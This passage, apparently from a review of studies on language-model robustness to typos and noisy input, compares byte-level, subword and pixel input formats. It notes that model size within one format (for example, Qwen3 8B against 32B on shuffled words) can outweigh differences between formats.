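| Zhao and colleagues | 10%, 40%, 70% | Keyboard layouts, and WikiTypo for one model | Tasks and typo rates |
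| Ganesh and colleagues | One, not stated | None | Requests and prompt |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 30% to 100% of words | For one of four edits | Problems and noise method |
| Altıntaş and colleagues | Fixed variants | None | Architecture, data mixture, number of training tokens |
| Hwang and colleagues | Fixed recipes | None | Training data and computing budget |
| Bao and colleagues | Fixed recipes | None | Starting weights of the main network |

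The last three rows provide most of the evidence on input format. In them, the benefit from byte input was large for H-Net, mixed for ByT5's tokenizer and absent on average for the penalised Llama conversion.

Differences within one input format can be much larger. The Qwen3 models that Zhuo and colleagues tested all use subword input, and the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions differ by less than three points on clean problems. With every eligible word shuffled, they score 14.0% and 62.2% respectively. A tester comparing a small subword model with a large byte-level one could see a gap of that size and wrongly attribute it to the byte-level input.

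No comparison for pixel input is as well controlled as H-Net's. Yang and colleagues' experiment comes close, but its targets are unequal. It is also one of the few to apply a look-alike dictionary at rising noise ratios and report both perplexity and accuracy. The results for larger models here are all task scores, so they don't show whether a model that stays accurate under noise also keeps its perplexity low on clean targets.
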